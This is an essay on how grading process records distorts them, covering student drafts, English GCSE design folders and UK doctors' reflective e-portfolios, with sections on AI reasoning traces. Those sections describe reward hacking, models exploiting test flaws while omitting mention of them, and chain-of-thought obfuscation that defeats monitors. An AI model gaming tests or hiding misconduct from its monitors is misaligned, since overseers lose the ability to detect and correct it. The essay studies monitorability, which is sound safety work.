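# Performative process: what happens once drafts and reasoning traces are graded

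## What a process record shows and what grading changes

A process record is any document offered as evidence of how a piece of work was made. Students hand in outlines, drafts and reflections with a finished essay, and many artificial intelligence (AI) systems write out their reasoning before they give an answer. Teachers and AI developers read these records because they often cannot tell from the finished work how it was made. A correct answer may rest on a faulty argument, and someone else may have written a student's essay. Once the record itself earns marks or rewards, it can become performative process, meaning material that looks like part of the process but was written to satisfy the reader and was not needed for the work.

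In LibreTexts' *Formal Outlines are Always Useful*, a chapter that argues against its own title, Kristin Milligan writes that students who are required to produce an outline tend to do so after revising and editing the essay, simply to meet the requirement. Such an outline matches the essay very well because the student took its points from the finished text. Milligan worked as a writing-centre tutor for more than six years, and her claim is a practitioner's impression rather than a count. Similar requirements were common. The US National Center for Education Statistics (NCES, 1996) reported that about half or more of pupils in grades 8 and 12 said their teachers always asked them to plan their writing and to write more than one draft.

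The Chinese company DeepSeek created a comparable situation when it trained R1, a language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. An earlier version sometimes mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, which made the text hard to follow. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports that during training the developers calculated what share of the words in the reasoning belonged to the target language and added that share to the model's score. The reasoning became more readable, but the model became slightly worse at its tasks, which suggests that some of the new wording helped readers without helping the model reach the answer. Nobody hid anything here, and a slight loss may be acceptable in exchange for legible text. But the wording of the reasoning now affected the score directly, much as the outline affects the student's mark.

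### From the record to the work

A teacher who finds three drafts behind an essay infers that the student worked through three versions. The inference holds only so far as drafts turn up more often behind essays whose authors worked that way than behind essays whose authors did not. If both kinds of essay come with drafts equally often, the drafts are no evidence either way, however detailed they are. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes this exact:

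odds of honest work after seeing drafts = odds before × (share of honest essays with drafts ÷ share of dishonest essays with drafts)

Suppose a teacher has 200 essays, half of them honest and half bought or copied. Drafts accompany 90% of the honest essays but only 10% of the dishonest ones, because few cheats bother to make drafts that nobody asks for. The teacher therefore sees 100 essays with drafts, 90 of them honest, so an essay with drafts is 90% likely to be honest. Then the school makes drafts compulsory, and the share of dishonest essays with drafts rises to 80%. The teacher now sees 170 essays with drafts, 90 of them honest, so an essay with drafts is only about 53% likely to be honest, barely above the 50% for all the essays. Even if every honest student also submitted drafts, the figure would be only about 56%.

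The ratio in the formula has fallen from 9 to about 1.1, although honest students write their drafts just as they did before. A more trusting teacher also learns little from the drafts now. If the teacher assumes that 80% of the class is honest, a student's drafts raise the probability that the student is honest to about 97% before the rule and about 82% after it.

The rule may still help by deterring cheating. If the work of faking drafts puts some students off, a larger share of the essays is honest, and the teacher can be more confident in any one of them. But that confidence comes from the deterrent, since the drafts themselves still barely help the teacher tell an honest essay from a dishonest one.

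### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Economists ran into the same pattern with monetary statistics. In an account that a blog reposted as *goodharts law* (2018), Charles Goodhart recalls that relationships between economic quantities had weakened in the disturbances of the early 1970s, and that they broke down most severely for the quantities policymakers had chosen as targets. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975, he said, in what he meant as a humorous, throwaway line, that any observed statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, 2018). By pressure he meant using the pattern to steer the economy.

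The version most people quote came later, from the study of universities. Hoskin (1996), in *The 'awful idea of accountability'*, wrote that every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern reworded this in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities, as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her example was the upper-second-class degree, which distinguishes less between students the more everyone expects it.

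Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how to evaluate social programmes, proposed a related law in the 1970s. He argued that the more a society relies on a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the greater the pressure to corrupt the indicator and the more it distorts the activity it is meant to monitor. In one of his examples, an experiment in Texarkana paid outside contractors according to how much their disadvantaged pupils improved on a test, and the contractors taught the answers to items on the final test. In another, police departments under pressure to solve more crimes used plea bargains to give burglars lighter sentences for confessing to additional break-ins, and some of those confessions were probably false.

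Goodhart's law describes a regularity that stops holding, as the link between drafts and honesty did in the invented school. Campbell's law adds that relying on an indicator also damages the work, as when the Texarkana pupils spent lessons on test answers. Both men had numbers in mind, but their laws can also apply to drafts and reasoning once these are graded. A teacher's mark for a folder of drafts and a training program's score for written reasoning are both numbers.

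### How a model acquires a record of its work

A language model writes text one word or part of a word at a time, and each piece it writes becomes part of the input for the next. Models solve many hard problems better when they write intermediate steps before the answer. Researchers call these steps a reasoning trace or chain of thought.

A reasoning trace can be part of a model's computation as well as a report of it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from several large AI developers and safety institutes, explains why. Nearly all leading models use a design called the transformer, which passes information through a stack of layers in one direction. A result from a late layer can reach an early layer again only through the written text. A calculation with enough dependent steps must therefore pass through the trace,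 which works like scratch paper. This is a good reason to expect information in the trace, with two limits. On easy tasks the model does not need the scratch paper, and what it writes there depends on habit. On hard tasks some of the relevant reasoning must appear, but other reasoning can stay in the network's internal activity. A trace is faithful if it reports the considerations and steps that produced the answer, and the transformer design does not guarantee this.

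Most of the habits come from reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a program scores the model's outputs and makes the behaviour behind high scores more likely. DeepSeek's earlier model, R1-Zero, is a clear example. For each question the model wrote 16 attempts. A simple rule checked the answers, for instance by comparing the number in a marked box with the known solution. The training program then compared each attempt's reward *r* with the average of its group:

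advantage = (*r* − mean of the group's rewards) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training made attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely. The model earned a second reward for placing its reasoning between the right markers, and neither reward depended on what the reasoning contained. DeepSeek-AI had not told the model how to reason. During training, its accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its traces grew much longer.

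An outcome reward is a score that depends only on the final answer or product, and a process reward is one that depends on the process record. The distinction goes back to work such as *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), which compared models trained on final answers alone with models trained on the individual steps. R1's language score is a very crude process reward, since it counts words and ignores whether the argument is good.

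The choice matters to anyone who wants to use the trace for oversight. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes training on outcomes as a search for whatever reasoning is most useful for reaching a high-scoring answer. The model is not penalized for writing down an embarrassing step. Korbak and colleagues add that a trace produced this way may contain things that training discourages in the answer, including an intention to misbehave. A monitor, meaning a person or a model that reads traces to detect misconduct, can look for these. OpenAI defines monitorability as how well a monitor can predict properties of interest about the model's behaviour. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues point out in *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) that monitorability lasts only while the reasoning remains coupled to what the model does.

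### What can happen to a graded record

Grading a record can improve the work, as teachers hope. Uesato and colleagues had people check the reasoning behind correct final answers. Among models trained by reinforcement learning directly on final answers, the best had at least one wrong step in 12.4% of these solutions, against 3.8% for the best model trained on steps. The annotators disagreed a good deal, so the exact gap is uncertain, but training on the steps seems to have improved them. Even an outline written after the draft can be useful, and it misleads only when the student presents it as the plan. Milligan recommends making one because it helps the writer see whether a paragraph is in the wrong place or an argument lacks development. Walvoord and colleagues, in *Functions of Outlining among College Students in Four Disciplines*, list summarising progress among the purposes for which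 students outlined.

A second possibility is padding. The student saves the essay under three names with a few words changed in each, or the model writes unnecessary checks of a result. The real steps are still in the record but are harder to find, and the amount of material is no longer evidence of effort.

The record may also be invented after the fact, like an outline that a student writes after finishing the essay. This can happen in a model even though the trace comes before the answer, because the model may already have computed the answer when it starts writing. Korbak and colleagues suggest testing for this by changing the trace and seeing whether the answer changes. A step is load-bearing if removing or corrupting it would change the final answer. If few steps are load-bearing, the trace may be more of a performance than a calculation. The student's outline would fail the same test,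 since deleting a heading wouldn't change the finished essay. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that when a grader scores individual steps, a model may learn to write steps that look correct to the grader but aren't.

Finally, the record may leave out what would lose marks. A student might delete a pasted passage before she saves the draft. Researchers call it obfuscation when a model's trace changes so that misconduct is harder to detect from it, but the misconduct continues. DeepSeek's later training shows how a developer with good intentions can create an incentive for omission. The helpfulness grader assessed only the final summary, to interfere less with the reasoning. The harmlessness grader assessed the reasoning too, so it could lower the score for content that appeared only there. Such a score cannot show whether risky content then disappears from the reasoning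 itself or only from its written form.

Omission is the most troublesome of these changes for a monitor, because it makes a trace that doesn't mention cheating weak evidence of honesty. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model is equally likely to be honest or to cheat, that a cheating model fails to mention it 10% of the time, and that an honest model never mentions cheating. A trace with no mention of cheating then makes honesty about 91% likely. If penalties raise the omission rate to 80%, the same trace makes honesty only about 56% likely.

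Some measurements can help tell these cases apart. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, separate legibility, whether a person can follow the reasoning, from coverage, whether the trace contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output. A missing step lowers coverage, though a padded trace can still have full coverage. A fluent invention is harder to catch. If a model copies an answer from a leaked key and then writes a valid derivation, a reader can follow every line and reach the same result, so both scores will be high. Emmons and colleagues present the method as a complement to stress-testing against deliberately evasive models.

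### Deception without a deceiver

A student who writes her outline last does so deliberately, because she has read the assignment and guessed what the teacher wants to see. Training can produce the same result in a model without any such intention.

Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a difficult programming task. Twelve fail, and four pass only by exploiting a flaw in the test. Three of those four mention the flaw in their traces. If a grader reads the traces and deducts points for these admissions, the highest-scoring attempt is the one that exploits the flaw without mentioning it, and training makes that combination more likely. After many rounds, the admissions become rare, while the exploit persists as long as it earns reward. The model doesn't need to represent a reader or aim to mislead one for this to happen. It is enough that its attempts vary and that the grader favors those without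 admissions. Whether models can also conceal their reasoning deliberately is a separate question, which Korbak and colleagues list among those that still need research.

This kind of selection can happen even when no grader reads the trace. The same parts of the network usually produce both the trace and the answer, so training that rewards good-looking answers may also make the reasoning look better. Developers may also read traces to find flaws in their training tasks and fix only the flaws they find there. Across several training runs, this would favour models whose traces don't show their exploits. But when OpenAI tracked monitorability over two of its large reinforcement learning runs, it found little change overall and some improvement in the early steps. It cautions that these are only two runs and that much larger ones could turn out differently.

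## Design portfolios in English schools

At 16, pupils in England take General Certificate of Secondary Education (GCSE) examinations in each of their subjects. In design and technology, a large part of the grade has come from a project in which the pupil chose a task, designed a solution, made it, and kept a portfolio of research, sketches and notes, often called a design folder. Pupils used the folder both to develop the design and to show an examiner how it had developed. Kimbell, Wheeler and colleagues (2007), in *e-scape portfolio assessment phase 2 report*, estimated that examination boards assessed about half a million pupils a year in this way, and that the folder accounted for about half of each pupil's marks.

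### How the folder became a product

Before about 1970 the examination boards set a written test and a practical test. Stables, in *The use of portfolios for assessment in Design and Technology Education*, describes how George Hicks, a chief examiner for the University of London's board, saw that neither test asked candidates to design something, make it and document their thinking along the way. The board's new examination required all three. Candidates soon learned that full marks depended on making their thinking very clear, so they collected their design drawings into a folder. This was not dishonest, because an examiner cannot credit a decision that left no trace, and a candidate who draws more neatly than she needs to for herself makes the work easier to follow.

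Examiners for the Oxford board's design examination, taken by 18-year-olds, also interviewed each candidate. An interviewer can ask why the candidate didn't develop a promising sketch, and a candidate who made the sketch only for show may struggle to answer. Stables believes that these conversations made the assessment more reliable and more valid. Interviewing half a million pupils a year would be much more work.

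The folder changed as examiners tied marks to the stages of a design process. Atkinson writes in *Key Factors Influencing Pupil Motivation in Design and Technology* that by the 1990s GCSE syllabuses prescribed the process and listed very specific criteria. Pupils had to provide evidence for every stage, whether or not it suited their product. Atkinson writes that the process had become a series of products. A pupil who had a good idea at once and tested it by building it would still need a page of alternatives.

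Schools had strong reasons to go along with this, because league tables compared them by their examination results and teachers therefore depended on the grades almost as much as their pupils did. Kimbell and colleagues report that teachers typically responded by imposing increasingly rigid formulas on the folders. Mike Ive, a former chief inspector of the subject, called some of the results "neat nonsense", and teachers joked about assessing a folder by weighing it. Stables recounts that, in reports from 2002, 2004 and 2011, school inspectors complained of superficial work and wasted time.

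### What pupils put in and left out

*I don't enjoy making the folder* (Welch, Barlex and Taylor, 2005) reports interviews with seven pupils aged 14 or 15 at one English school. The three girls and four boys were interviewed in separate groups, each for up to an hour. Teachers had picked pupils who were highly motivated, interested in the subject and likely to get very good grades. The sample is too small to show how common a habit was. But design folders ought to have worked well for these pupils, so their complaints are hard to attribute to a dislike of designing and making.

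All but one of the pupils chose what went into their portfolios. One girl left out ideas she thought weren't good enough, such as the "little scribbles" that got her started. Another put rough sketches of designs that looked too hard to make at the back of her folder. An examiner would therefore see fewer false starts than the pupils had made.

The boys also included material they saw no use for. They found drawing difficult and didn't enjoy it, yet each showed the researchers up to four pages of sketches. One said his teacher had told the class to sketch. "If it wasn't to get marks I wouldn't," he said, adding that he would build the product straight away. One girl described earning a few marks for a tally chart and a few more for presenting it in other ways, such as spider diagrams, which she considered pointless.

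The boy's sketches fit the definition of performative process because he drew them for the marks and did not think his product needed them. The sketches were real, though, and if he drew them before he started building, the folder showed the order of his work correctly but was still misleading about how he designed. He may also have underestimated how much they helped, since a pupil can notice a problem in a drawing and fix it without giving the drawing much credit.

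Other comments support that possibility. One boy admitted doing as little as he needed to in his folder, but said that putting an idea on paper let him see what it was and change it. He disliked keeping a folder but thought it a good idea because it helped him keep track of what to do next. One girl looked through hers at the start of every lesson, and all three girls valued their friends' comments on their ideas. A single folder could contain both pages that the pupil relied on and pages made for the examiner, who would have trouble telling them apart.

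Welch and colleagues suggest splitting the folder into a sketchbook for ideas, a "job bag" for recording the work as it happens, and a showcase for selected finished pieces. This would give rough sketches a place of their own. But teachers could still use all three for assessment, and a pupil whose teacher marks the sketchbook has a reason to tidy it.

Atkinson followed 50 pupils aged 15 and 16, in eight schools in north-east England, through their GCSE projects in 1995–96 and watched them make their folders. Very few completed a folder without considerable pressure from their teachers. Teachers persuaded the motivated pupils to "pretty-up" existing work and fill gaps in the process. In some schools, teachers made many of the design decisions themselves, and pupils moved quickly to making the product. These pupils often wrote about their decisions afterwards, in their own time, while assembling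 the folder. In schools where teachers and pupils discussed the design at greater length, pupils who enjoyed designing produced folders that showed real creative thinking and included many reworked sheets, while those who disliked it produced numerous sheets aimed at the assessment criteria, with little sign of a designer's thinking.

Pupils in the schools where teachers took over got better results, averaging 2.50 for the project on a four-point scale, against 1.72 in the other schools, although their folders contained little evidence of designers' thinking. Atkinson attributes the higher marks to earlier deadlines, which left these pupils extra time to finish. The marks also covered the whole project, including the object the pupil made. Her observations are good evidence that pupils wrote parts of the record afterwards, but they do not show how many marks this earned.

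### Creativity and marks

Kimbell and colleagues describe a government strategy group's concern that the folders favoured well-organised pupils who followed the rules over innovative ones. Atkinson had asked in *Does the Need for High Levels of Performance Curtail ...* (2000) whether the pressure for good results limits pupils' higher-order thinking in their projects. In her later summary of the argument, teachers who needed high marks encouraged pupils to keep to the criteria, because an original line of thought might leave no evidence that an examiner could credit.

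Her figures do not support the simplest version of this complaint. Atkinson (2004), in *A Comparison of the Relationship Between Creativity, Learning Style Preference and Achievement*, sorted 50 GCSE pupils from eight north-eastern schools into four levels of creativity and compared their project marks. From the least to the most creative group, the average marks were 31% (17 pupils), 57% (12), 42% (nine) and 61% (12). More creative pupils tended to do better overall, but marks did not rise steadily with creativity.

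The creativity scores came from a test in which pupils drew their responses, and Atkinson acknowledged that there was little proof of its validity. The comparison also cannot show how the same pupils would have done under a freer scheme. Creative pupils might have earned higher marks than their classmates while producing less adventurous work than they were capable of.

Atkinson used a computer test to separate pupils who tend to think in words from those who tend to think in images. Among the most creative pupils, those who thought in words averaged 73% and those who thought in images averaged 50%. The groups were small, but the difference fits what she had seen in the schools, where teachers could follow ideas more easily in writing than in drawings. If she is right, some of the marks meant for thinking rewarded how easily teachers could follow it, in a subject where drawing is one of the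 main ways to think.

McLaren (2012), in *Assessment is for learning*, found similar problems in Scotland and in technology education elsewhere. She argues that assessment tended to produce an "artificial retrospective record" of what pupils thought the assessor might want, and that stopping to neatly record every stage slowed and discouraged them.

### Recording the work as it happens

Richard Kimbell and his colleagues at Goldsmiths, University of London, tried to remove the need for a record made afterwards. Between 2003 and 2004 they developed a design task that pupils completed in six hours, usually over two mornings. In one version, pupils redesigned the box around a light bulb so that the empty box could become part of a lamp or lighting display. After the teacher introduced the task, pupils handled a collection of objects meant to suggest ideas. They put their first ideas in a marked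 space in a booklet, then swapped booklets in groups of three and added to one another's ideas. Once pupils had their own booklets back, each group discussed the ideas, and each pupil developed a design on paper or by building models. At set points, pupils stopped to think about who would use the product and where.

The e-scape project followed in 2005 and replaced the paper booklet with handheld computers. Pupils could write, draw, take photographs and record their voices without leaving the workshop. The teacher controlled the sequence of the task through a remote server, which sent instructions to the devices and automatically compiled the pupils' work into portfolios on a website. In June and July 2006 the team ran a national pilot in 14 schools and collected 250 portfolios from pupils aged 14 and 15.

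Stables, who worked on the project, describes the prompts that pupils received on the device. They might be asked to photograph their work so far, or to record themselves saying what was working, what wasn't and what they would do next. They might also be asked to show the work to a critical friend or film a model in use. By the end of the session the portfolio was almost complete. A final prompt invited pupils to review it and add comments with hindsight, which gave them a sensible place to record thoughts they did not have during the work.

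This makes it much harder to invent a design history afterwards. A pupil who has already built a lamp cannot easily pretend that she considered three other designs first, because the website received her early pages before she built it. To fake the history, she would have to arrive with a solution and act out a believable route to it within six hours, with a teacher in the room. Some pupils might manage that, but far fewer than could add a page of alternatives to a paper folder the night before the deadline. By Bayes' rule, the record becomes better evidence because fewer of the pupils who worked some other way can produce it.

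Supervision also helps establish who did the work. Stables explains in *Assessment* that coursework made up 60% of GCSE assessment when the examinations began in 1988, and that a shift began in 2009 towards "controlled assessment", coursework done under examination conditions to rule out cheating and help from parents. Software that records a student's typing applies a similar idea to essays.

Live capture would do much less to stop the boy who sketched for marks. He would have drawn his sketches when prompted, and the website would have received them in the right order, but he could still have built his first idea. The prompts may even make this easier, since every pupil can tell from them when the examiner expects an idea or a doubt. A pupil whose design is going well has a reason to find something wrong with it when prompted to say what isn't working.

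Pupils could also treat the recording as a literal performance. Stables recalls some who explained their projects in a rap or sang a song, and others who spoke with "absolute honesty" about their mistakes. Their confidence and openness struck her, and she may well have been right about them. But a pupil who admitted a mistake because they thought examiners liked reflection could sound much the same.

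Kimbell and colleagues have a good reply to this objection. They report that everything they did to collect evidence also helped pupils with the task. If a pause to review the design leads to a better lamp, the pause is part of the designing, and the pupil's motive for recording it matters less. One could test the claim by giving the task to similar pupils without the prompts and comparing the lamps. If the prompted pupils made better lamps, that would show the prompts helped. Even so, their portfolios would show how they design when told what to do next, and an examiner may want to know how they design alone. Two timed mornings may also favour quick thinkers over pupils who would improve a design over several months.

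The purpose of the record matters too. McLaren's version of e-scape in Scotland, which ran for a year from April 2009 with 140 secondary and 165 primary pupils, was mainly for feedback. Teachers could comment on portfolios in progress, and pupils could act on the comments. Pupils who hid a difficulty would miss out on help with it, so they had some reason to be candid that they wouldn't have in an examination. They may still have wanted to impress the teacher, and many disliked hearing their own recorded voices.

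The English pilot was designed mainly to test the system. Teachers had spent years learning what pleased the judges in paper folders, but they had not had time to learn which kinds of photograph or recording did. A national examination would give them that time, and schools would again be under pressure from league tables.

### Judging portfolios in pairs

The e-scape team also changed how examiners graded the work. Teachers usually mark a portfolio by giving it a separate score for each item on a list of criteria. Kimbell argues in *Holism and the Challenge of Teachers' Judgement* that teachers can more easily compare two pupils' portfolios in front of them than compare one portfolio with abstract criteria that may not fit it. The team therefore used comparative judgement, a method that dates from the 1920s. A judge looks at two portfolios and decides only which is better, based on agreed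 criteria. The judge then compares another pair, and other judges compare the same portfolios with other ones.

A statistical method called Rasch analysis turns these wins and losses into a ranking. It gives each portfolio a value, chosen so that the difference between two values predicts how often one portfolio would beat the other. If portfolio A has the value *a* and portfolio B has the value *b*, then:

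probability that A beats B = *e*^(*a* − *b*) ÷ (1 + *e*^(*a* − *b*))

Here *e* is a constant, about 2.718. Portfolios with equal values each have a 50% chance of winning. If A is one unit ahead, its chance is about 73%, and if it is two units ahead, about 88%. A computer finds the values that best fit all the judges' decisions. A portfolio that wins half its comparisons against strong work ends up higher than one that wins half against weak work. The values also rank portfolios that no judge has seen side by side.

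In the 2006 pilot, seven judges completed three rounds of comparisons, and each portfolio was compared at least 17 times. For 250 portfolios, this comes to at least 2,125 decisions, or roughly 300 per judge. Because several judges saw each portfolio, one careless or unusually harsh judge had limited influence. Kimbell and colleagues report that the standard error of a portfolio's position, which measures the uncertainty in its ranking, was significantly lower than in conventional portfolio marking.

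Researchers often express the reliability of such a ranking as a number from 0 to 1, where a higher number means that less of the spread between portfolios is due to chance. *Adaptive Comparative Judgment for reliable on-line assessment* describes a development of the e-scape method in which teachers judge online and software uses the results so far to choose the next pairs. When 23 teachers and examiners ranked 564 geography essays with adaptive comparative judgement, the reliability was 0.97. That is very high, but adaptive pairing can inflate the figure. A portfolio that wins its first comparisons by luck then meets different opponents from one that loses by luck, which can push their values further apart than the quality of the work justifies. Later investigations found a problem with the adaptive procedure.

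Five of the seven judges in the pilot had also helped to run the activity in schools, and a sixth taught at one of the schools that took part. People who know a task this well may agree about it more readily than examiners who have only read the instructions. Kimbell writes that in the next phase the team had to show that the system could work in other subjects and for hundreds of thousands of candidates. *Moderation of non-exam assessments* (2022) later explored the method as a way to apply the same marking standard to coursework from different schools.

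Reliability, however high, measures only whether judges would produce much the same ranking again. Suppose two pupils make equally good lamps. One changes her mind twice and records this in a few hurried notes. The other settles on a design in the first ten minutes, then invents two changes of mind and describes them vividly whenever prompted by the device. If all seven judges prefer the second portfolio, they agree perfectly but are all wrong about how the second pupil worked. Adding judges would make the ranking more precise without correcting this mistake. Nobody had asked the judges which account was genuine, though, and better design work may deserve to win in any case.

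Kimbell notes that teachers rank their own classes remarkably accurately, partly because they compare pupils directly and partly because they know them well. Outsiders using comparative judgement also make direct comparisons, but they don't know the pupils, and that knowledge might have helped a teacher notice an invented change of mind. To measure how much this matters, researchers could give some pupils a finished solution in advance, ask them to act out the process of reaching it, and mix their portfolios with those of pupils who started from nothing. If the judges could not tell the two groups apart, even a perfectly reliable ranking would not be evidence of how the pupils had worked.

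## Doctors' written reflections after the Bawa-Garba case

Doctors training to become general practitioners (GPs) in the United Kingdom write about patients they have seen, and what they learned from them, in an online e-portfolio. A supervising GP, called a trainer, reads the entries. *Trainee engagement with reflection in online portfolios* (Emery, Jackson and Herrick, 2021) explains that trainees use these reflections to show that they have covered the curriculum and met the standards of the General Medical Council (GMC), which licenses doctors. Trainees cannot qualify for independent practice without them.

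In one kind of entry, the significant event analysis, the trainee describes a mistake that harmed a patient or could have done so, works out what to learn from it and plans how to learn it. A doctor who writes down a missed diagnosis may wonder whether a court will read it, which is a more serious risk than the few marks a pupil might have lost for leaving a false start in her design folder.

Doctors continue to reflect on their work after training. *Reflective practice for patient benefit* (Wakeling, Holmes and colleagues, 2019) describes the annual appraisal, at which a colleague evaluates a doctor's reflection on the past year's work. The GMC uses five satisfactory appraisals to help decide whether the doctor keeps a licence.

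### The trial and the tribunal

In 2011 Jack Adcock, aged six, died of sepsis at Leicester Royal Infirmary after staff were slow to recognise how ill he was. Hadiza Bawa-Garba, a trainee paediatrician, was treating him on a day when the hospital was short of staff and test results arrived late. In November 2015 a jury convicted her of gross negligence manslaughter, and she received a suspended prison sentence. A tribunal then suspended her from practice for a year. The GMC considered this too lenient and appealed, and in January 2018 the High Court ordered her removal from the medical register. She won her appeal that August, which restored the suspension. Gorton and Goessler add in *Can trainees' personal reflections be used in Court?* that the tribunal let her return to work, under conditions, from July 2019.

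By early 2018 many doctors believed the prosecution had used the reflections in Bawa-Garba's e-portfolio against her. Emery and her co-authors trace this belief to a 2017 report in the medical journal *BMJ* that the reflections had played a part in the trial.

The Medical Protection Society, which represented her, says this is wrong. Its adviser Bradshaw writes in *E-portfolios, reflections and the case of Dr Bawa-Garba* that neither the court nor the jury saw the e-portfolio reflection. The society had a reason to reassure doctors, because it wanted them to go on reflecting, but the prosecution barrister also told the GPs' magazine Pulse that the document "did not feature at all" in the trial. Pulse's *Revealed* also reports that the judge's 160 pages of summing-up and jury instructions do not mention her reflections.

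Something Bawa-Garba had said did reach the lawyers by another route. After Jack's death the consultant on call, Stephen O'Riordan, met her to discuss what had happened. His notes on the conversation became part of his evidence, along with an attached "trainee encounter form" that she had not signed. Bradshaw says that neither side referred to the form in court and that the jury did not consider it. Nicholl (2018), in *The role of reflection in the post Bawa-Garba era*, replies that the prosecution barrister still had it to help him cross-examine her. Nicholl was a source for the original *BMJ* story, and he cites her supervisor, Jonathan Cusack, who gave evidence at the trial. Both accounts can be true, since a barrister can draw questions from a document that the jury never sees. So doctors were wrong about the e-portfolio but had some reason to worry about speaking frankly to a senior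 colleague.

A third account concerns the regulator. The 2021 paper's abstract states that Bawa-Garba's e-portfolio entries informed a GMC investigation. *Has the Bawa-Garba case had an effect on trainee engagement*, an earlier conference abstract by Emery and Jackson, says she was asked to release them. Neither gives a source. According to Bradshaw, Bawa-Garba chose to show the tribunal some personal reflections, though not the e-portfolio statement, as evidence that she had improved. The GMC's chair, replying to Nicholl, wrote that the GMC does not ask doctors for reflective notes when it investigates a concern, but conceded that one of its standard letters could have been clearer about this. Cusack, quoted by Gorton and Goessler, remembers hours of cross-examination at the tribunal in which Bawa-Garba's "portfolio and reflection were extensively discussed".

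Most likely, Bawa-Garba's own side introduced at least some of her reflections at the tribunal, and the GMC's barrister then asked about them. The claim that the GMC demanded her e-portfolio entries has much weaker support.

### What the trainees stopped writing

Emery interviewed seven GP trainees and four trainers in South Yorkshire between March and June 2018, while Bawa-Garba was off the register. All seven trainees said they had changed what they put in their portfolios. They still wrote about complicated patients and ethical dilemmas, but they had become reluctant to submit significant event analyses about mistakes and near misses.

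These were the entries they had found most useful. One trainee said she had learned most from writing about errors she might have avoided, and added, "I won't do those anymore". Another said he wasn't learning if he was being cautious. The trainers had changed too. One now told trainees that minor events were fine for the portfolio but to leave out anything with possible legal consequences. As in the design classes, the supervisor was helping to shape the record, although this trainer wanted to protect the trainee and regretted having to give the advice.

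Doctors who had qualified abroad seemed the most exposed. Four of the seven trainees had qualified abroad, three in Nigeria and one in Pakistan, and they identified closely with Bawa-Garba, who was born in Nigeria but studied medicine in Leicester. One said the case was always on his mind because he was a foreign-trained doctor from a minority. His concern had some basis, since 1.2% of doctors who had qualified outside the UK were referred to the GMC between 2012 and 2017, compared with 0.5% of UK graduates. Three of the four trainers also thought that international graduates recorded more facts and less reflection, which gives a lawyer more to use and leaves a trainer with less evidence of learning.

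The study covered only eleven people from one training scheme, so it cannot show how common any of this was. The researchers did not count significant event analyses before and after the case, so they could not check the trainees' accounts against their portfolios. Emery was a GP trainee and knew some of the participants, which may have made them franker or more inclined to agree with her. She also brought up a high-profile case as a prompt in six of the seven trainee interviews. The interviews took place at the height of the controversy, and a trainee who said then that they would never write about a mistake again might well have changed their mind a year later. But the trainers were describing advice they had given themselves, so the study is decent evidence that the omission happened and of how it happened.

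### Larger surveys

*Factors Affecting Engagement With Portfolio-Based Reflection Among Internal Medicine Trainees* (Lodge, Neptune and Tun, 2024) surveyed hospital doctors in north-west England, for whom written reflection is encouraged but optional. Of 592 trainees, 243 replied, and 198 of them wrote reflections. About 81% of the writers worried about how the GMC might use their notes, compared with 62% of the non-writers, which is the opposite of what we would expect if fear mainly stopped doctors from writing. Worry about legal use was almost equally common, at 55% of writers and 58% of non-writers. The paper reports even this small difference as statistically significant, but with only 45 non-writers it could easily be chance.

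The groups also differed in other ways. None of the non-writers had qualified in the UK, and few had ever been taught about reflection. When the researchers asked for the main barrier to writing, 47% of all respondents chose lack of time and 32% said they saw no benefit. Only about 11% chose fear of the GMC or the law.

Of the writers, 81% had also written about a bad clinical outcome. This doesn't necessarily contradict the South Yorkshire trainees, because a patient can do badly without the doctor having made a mistake. The survey also had no question about what people had left out, so a trainee who described a patient's death but omitted her own delay in calling for help would count as having written about a bad outcome.

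Emery, Jackson and Mitchell (2024), in *'I feel many of my reflections are forced'*, come closer to that question. They analysed comments from 422 international graduates in GP training, who had answered a national survey in 2021, and interviewed another 11 in 2022 and 2023. Time was again the most common complaint. Fewer mentioned fear of legal consequences, but those who did felt strongly about it. One interviewee described deleting passages in case "some smart lawyer somewhere" twisted his words. Another participant wrote that, after the Bawa-Garba case, certain reflections seemed to need editing. The survey had a response rate of only 14% and included no UK graduates for comparison, but the study shows that some doctors were still censoring themselves years after the appeal.

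The case cannot explain every portfolio with little reflection in it. Wakeling and colleagues examined the portfolios of 18 Scottish doctors who were appraised between November 2015 and July 2016, before the *BMJ* report. Most had written little reflection, though some had uploaded many documents, one of them 115 for just two sections. Their accounts of significant events usually ran to a few paragraphs, with a sentence or two on what had changed.

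### Guidance and legal protection

After the High Court's decision, some doctors wanted to stop written reflection altogether. MDDUS's *Reflective practice*, an article by a defence organisation for doctors, recounts that local medical committees lobbied the British Medical Association to advise against it. The GMC warned that doctors who did not reflect could put their licences at risk. Bradshaw (2018), in *E-portfolios and the Dr Bawa-Garba case*, pointed out that a doctor who fails to disclose an incident at appraisal may also face questions about honesty. Doctors were therefore safest if their portfolios contained plenty of reflection but nothing that could harm them.

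*Gross negligence manslaughter in healthcare*, the 2018 report of a review led by Norman Williams for the government, says that some clinicians had stopped recording reflections, or even reflecting at all. Since 2015 the GMC had held a general power to demand information from doctors under investigation, including their reflective notes. The panel heard no suggestion that the GMC had ever used the power to obtain such notes. Doctors changed what they wrote because of what they believed might happen, and a promise not to use the power did little to reassure those who no longer trusted the regulator.

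The panel recommended that the power no longer cover reflective notes. It rejected full legal privilege, which would have kept the notes out of court, because no other profession has it and because courts should be able to see relevant evidence. The barristers' chambers 2 Hare Court (2018) objected that the regulator could still get a doctor's reflections by the more likely route, from a hospital investigating an incident.

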